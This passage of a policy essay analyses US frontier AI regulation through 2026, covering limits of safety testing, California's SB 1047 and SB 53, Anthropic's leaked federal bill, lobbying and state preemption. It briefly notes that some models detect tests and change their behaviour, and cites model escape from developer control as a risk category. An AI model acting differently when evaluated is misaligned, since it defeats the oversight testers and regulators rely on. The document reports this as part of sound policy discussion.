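Testers also lack agreed limits on acceptable risk. Suppose novices can complete six of the ten steps in making a pathogen with a model's help, and four with the internet alone. One developer might call this a material risk of mass deaths, while another might disagree because the remaining four steps are the hard ones. Under the state laws, each could write its own view into its framework, publish the same result, act differently and still comply.

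Results also depend on how many attempts the tester makes. If a model can break into a certain network on one attempt in 200, a tester who makes 10 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no success. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent. An attacker may be willing to make that many. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment and its results but does not specify how many attempts a developer must make or report. Some models can also detect tests and change their behaviour, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

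#### The reply to the objection

Supporters of binding rules can answer that all these faults affect voluntary testing just as much. A CAISI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement uses the same tests and faces the same staff shortage and disputes over thresholds. If the results are too unreliable for a regulator, they are also a poor basis for a company's decision to release a model to millions of people.

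The reply is mostly right, but a law can make one of the faults worse. Commercial pressure already gives a developer some reason to make 10 attempts instead of 1,000, and it has another if a bad result could lead to a ban or a large fine. The best remedy is to let outsiders design the tests and decide how many attempts to make. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming the methods a company has chosen. None of the three state laws requires this.

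A statute is also harder to correct than an agreement, unless legislators let an agency update the tests, much as New York has done for reporting.

Binding rules could also help fund better testing methods. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws. These fees cover only administration, so legislators would have to extend them to testing and research. If five developers split the $22 million in the calculation above, each would pay $4.4 million, less than 1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

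A requirement can also create a market for audits. Evaluators have more reason to hire and train staff if they know that every large developer will need an audit in 2028, and Illinois gave them almost 18 months' notice. But the new firms may compete by being quick and undemanding. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and propose an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors. California's compulsory register of auditors will not begin until a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

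How mature the science of evaluation needs to be depends on what the results are used for. If a model breaks into three of ten well-defended networks, that result is useful to hospitals and power companies even if nobody agrees on how many break-ins are too many. A regulator that wants to block the model needs an agreed limit, or at least a good argument that three is too many. The immaturity of the science is therefore a serious objection to automatic bans based on test scores, but a weak objection to rules that require developers to test their models, publish the results and let outsiders check them.

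Mowshowitz used to worry that officials would carry out a law like SB 27 badly or too aggressively, but now supports even the bill's limits on the pace of development because Mowshowitz thinks AI could begin improving itself within a year. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to wait for better tests before giving officials that much power.

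## What lobbying and legislation reveal about the positions

The leaders of the main American AI companies now publicly endorse limits on frontier AI, so their statements are no longer a very good way to tell their positions apart. The companies' conduct when legislators were considering a bill is better evidence, because a company that helps or weakens a bill changes rules it will have to follow.

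Three explanations of that conduct make different predictions. If companies act out of commercial interest, they will support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. If the actors sincerely disagree about risk, they should keep their positions even when doing so becomes expensive. If they mainly disagree about what can pass, people who want the same law will back different bills, and will ask for more when they think more can pass.

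### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to narrow the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener made many of the changes it requested. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes the letter Dario Amodei then sent to Governor Newsom, in which he wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

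Amodei recounted the bill's history in a post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He writes that Anthropic soon expected a veto unless at least one large AI company became neutral, and that Anthropic, with 500 employees, was not yet large. For several weeks he spent hours a day rereading the bill, asking other companies about their objections and drafting alternatives. He thinks the effort to soften the industry's opposition nearly succeeded, but the other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further.

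Both sides attacked Anthropic for this. Amodei says one investor made mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright, but the attacks from safety advocates surprised him more. He thinks many of them overestimated the bill's chances because it was so popular on social media, and that by pushing too strong a bill they helped the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026.

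The veto supports part of this account. Newsom rejected the softened bill, so he would very probably have rejected the original too. But the veto doesn't show that the amendments brought the bill closer to becoming law. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and a neutral letter from Google would not have changed that. The advocates are also hard to blame for the opposing coalition, since companies and investors had reason to organise against whichever serious bill came first.

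### SB 53 and the states that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, although it too applies mainly to the largest developers, so his stated objection to SB 1047 was probably not his only reason for the veto. Between the two decisions, he assembled a working group of academics and industry experts. The new bill required much less than SB 1047, and its drafters also removed a requirement for outside audits before it passed.

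Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Critics have since accused Anthropic of supporting a watered-down law. Amodei replies that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that the bill's author had to compromise to keep at least one other large company neutral. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an earlier exchange in which Amodei said Anthropic was "not the limiting factor" in the bill's strength.

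Amodei's account of the negotiations is hard to check, but Anthropic's later conduct fits it. He says that SB 53 allowed the company to pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in the Illinois law, which includes the yearly audit that California had dropped.

The Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic's support for it has put the company at odds with other large companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal's schedule is more demanding than that of Anthropic's own federal plan, which has risk reports every six months. Commercial interest could still explain some of Anthropic's support, because it already has evaluators working inside the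 company and may therefore face a smaller extra cost than its rivals.

The split is more awkward for OpenAI, which told Congress in June that independent audits should be mandatory and that federal law should build on existing state laws. OpenAI could sincerely support one audit a year and oppose three assessments. It could also think that no single state should go so far ahead of the others. But it mainly praised state laws that had already passed, and Massachusetts is a test of whether it wants states to keep legislating.

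### The cancelled signing in May 2026

President Trump cancelled the May signing after the White House had already invited AI executives to the Oval Office. Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft along with Musk and Zuckerberg, reportedly called it "just something doomers wanted", according to Tech Policy Press. The text Trump signed in June was nearly identical, except that it cut government access from 90 days to 30.

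Commercial interest explains this episode less well than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI had the models most likely to cross a threshold for hacking ability, so a long review would have delayed them first, yet both had indicated support for the draft. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta were further behind and had less to lose immediately. Commercial interest could still explain the companies' positions if the leaders wanted the government's endorsement, or if the companies behind them feared a review that would delay them just as they caught up. But it could also have explained the opposite positions, so this episode is little evidence that it was the motive.

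Sacks's remark suggests a real disagreement about risk. He thought the order served people whose fears he did not share, and he accepted it once the review was short enough not to slow releases. Musk's position is harder to interpret because he supported SB 1047 less than two years before lobbying against a voluntary review. If his view of the danger stayed the same, something else, such as distrust of federal reviewers, must help explain the change.

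OpenAI and Anthropic praised the signed order, but they had been willing to accept the longer review, so their praise does not mean that they wanted the shorter one. The shorter review did not satisfy Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an opponent of government testing, who still called the order a win for the "military-industrial complex" and wrote of its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

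### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
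- An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that a catastrophe on the scale defined in California's law was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

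Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act subjects them to standards and licensing, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Anthropic's own June framework had suggested safeguards against this.

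The rules for blocking a model drew the angriest response. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is now.

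Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, yet Anthropic (2025) had written in its endorsement of SB 53 that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

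*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) noted that a company known for promoting safety was now on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft only put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In his statement, reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he promised clearer wording on what states could still do, including on evaluator standards and on a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold borrowed from California.

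Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Stanciuc is right, the bill might have prevented a repeat of the June letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Mowshowitz, as quoted by Hashim, thinks fear of another such letter shaped the whole text, and that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

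### Amodei's account of the disagreement

In his December post, Amodei agrees with critics that Anthropic should not have presented the draft in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He says he had not read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to get a bill through Congress. For a serious attempt, he says, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks talking to legislators, much as he had worked on SB 1047.

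This makes an oversight more plausible than a deliberate retreat, but the draft could still do harm, because congressional staff who are short of time may start from whatever text they have. For this reason, Mowshowitz objects to offering a weak bill as a "template or anchor".

Amodei gives two reasons why he and safety advocates judge the same bills differently. First, they disagree about how strong a bill can be and still pass. Second, he argues, Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps it see how a rule would work in practice and what bad incentives it might create. He admits that the company has some bias, but asks critics not to dismiss its arguments for that reason alone.

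Amodei's main example is the power to block a model. He thinks a law that makes an agency go to court to block a release may be stricter in practice than one that lets it block any release at will, even though the second sounds stricter. Officials who must justify their decision to a court have to gather evidence and apply a consistent standard. If they can act at will, they don't have to follow a rigorous process and may approve models too easily.

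The events of June 2026 fit only part of this argument. Officials acted without a public standard, but they were not lenient, since two models were withdrawn and one release was delayed. They could still use their discretion to go easy on a company they liked. The drawbacks of a court process also depend on the danger. Mowshowitz argues that some frontier risks are irreversible, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. A short emergency block followed by a prompt hearing would meet much of that concern while still making officials explain themselves.

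Even if Amodei is right about courts, his argument does not justify the draft's wording, because a judge can demand evidence from the government and also consider what might happen if the model stays available. The list of harms that Calvin criticised protects the developer without making the agency more rigorous.

The timing also counts against the political explanation. If Anthropic always seeks the strongest bill that can pass, its requests should have grown stronger by October, after AI agents had attacked real systems over the summer. Instead it was circulating text that was weaker in important respects than a bipartisan bill already in Congress. Amodei responds that his policy team was still working separately on his newer ideas about slowing AI progress. That explains why those ideas were missing, but the framework had already proposed narrower preemption and better safeguards for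 choosing evaluators than the text contained.

### Campaign money and the midterm elections

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Amodei describes funding a counterweight to Leading the Future as part of a period when Anthropic was mostly trying to stop bad laws.

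On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the essay names no role for government and no means of enforcement. Brockman could therefore consistently want companies to limit themselves and also pay to defeat politicians who would limit them by law. But OpenAI's own blueprint asks for a law, so its president's donation is harder to reconcile with its official policy.

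After the November elections, Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety rules had done well, but that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results therefore show that a large budget could not guarantee the election of legislators friendly to the industry, but they do not show that voters endorsed compulsory testing. Parekh notes that governors who had campaigned for tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

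### How far commercial interest explains Anthropic

Anthropic's commercial and safety motives are hard to separate because of how it sees its own role. Amodei argues that a company can pull competitors towards safer practices most effectively when it is the leader, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. On that view, a decision that brings in revenue usually serves the mission too, so the company's motives are easier to judge from decisions that go against its commercial interests.

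In October Calvin listed nine actions that made him doubt Anthropic. They included its decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally, its comment after the September accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had disadvantaged the company, among them supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices disadvantaged Anthropic, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

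Anthropic's support for state laws is probably the best evidence of conviction, because the company could have stayed neutral. That support also brought hostility from the Trump administration, which Amodei thinks partly explains how some departments have treated Anthropic. The draft bill is the best evidence of self-protection. Anthropic may have both motives, since it wants strict rules for the industry and has also had its newest products switched off by a government letter. This gives legislators reason to trust Anthropic more when it asks for duties on itself than when it asks for limits on the regulator.

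### Why preemption divides the actors

In May 2025 Congress was considering a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members to vote against it, which irritated White House officials. That dispute was fairly simple, because the bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange for the state ones.

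On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have made the leading developers open up their models in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose it, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) explains. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but still judged it worse than nothing because it overrode so many state laws.

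People who agree about testing can therefore end up on opposite sides of the same bill.

| | Compulsory testing or audits | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Prefers voluntary testing | Wants it; the president signed an order to curtail state laws |
| OpenAI | Supports a CAISI test and yearly audits, with no power to block | Supports it for frontier risks |
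| Anthropic | Supports both, with a power to block | Accepts it narrowly, in return for a strong federal law; its leaked draft went further |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Support outside evaluators | Support it |
| Bullock | Supports the June draft's safety framework | Considers the June draft's version too broad |

An example with invented numbers shows why the override can matter as much as the tests. Suppose state laws provide 3 points of safety in 2027 and gain 2 points a year as legislatures strengthen them. A federal law that replaces them provides 6 points every year, because only Congress can update it. The federal law provides more safety in 2027 and 2028 but less from 2029, and by the end of 2030 each approach has provided a total of 24 points.

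Someone who fears a catastrophe within two years might then prefer the federal law, even if it could not improve. But fast progress also makes rigid rules outdated sooner. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". In the example, a federal law that gained even 1 point a year would provide 30 points by the end of 2030.

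Preemption is also a way to win votes in Congress. Cimino says some members have "deep reservations" about an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. Preemption gives developers that operate nationwide a single set of rules, and it satisfies sceptical legislators by limiting what California can regulate. Safety advocates give up existing state laws and the chance to pass stronger ones.

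The November elections gave advocates less reason to accept a weak federal law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, and several states are considering tougher rules, so advocates can wait for a better federal law or win more in the states. But President Trump can veto a bill, and he has already tried to curtail state AI laws, so a bill that leaves the states completely free may have trouble becoming law.

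As a compromise between leaving states free to regulate and overriding their rules entirely, Congress could override only the state duties that a federal duty replaces. This would come close to the federal floor Amodei now wants and protect the states' other powers, but it would give opponents of state regulation much less of what they want in return for their votes.
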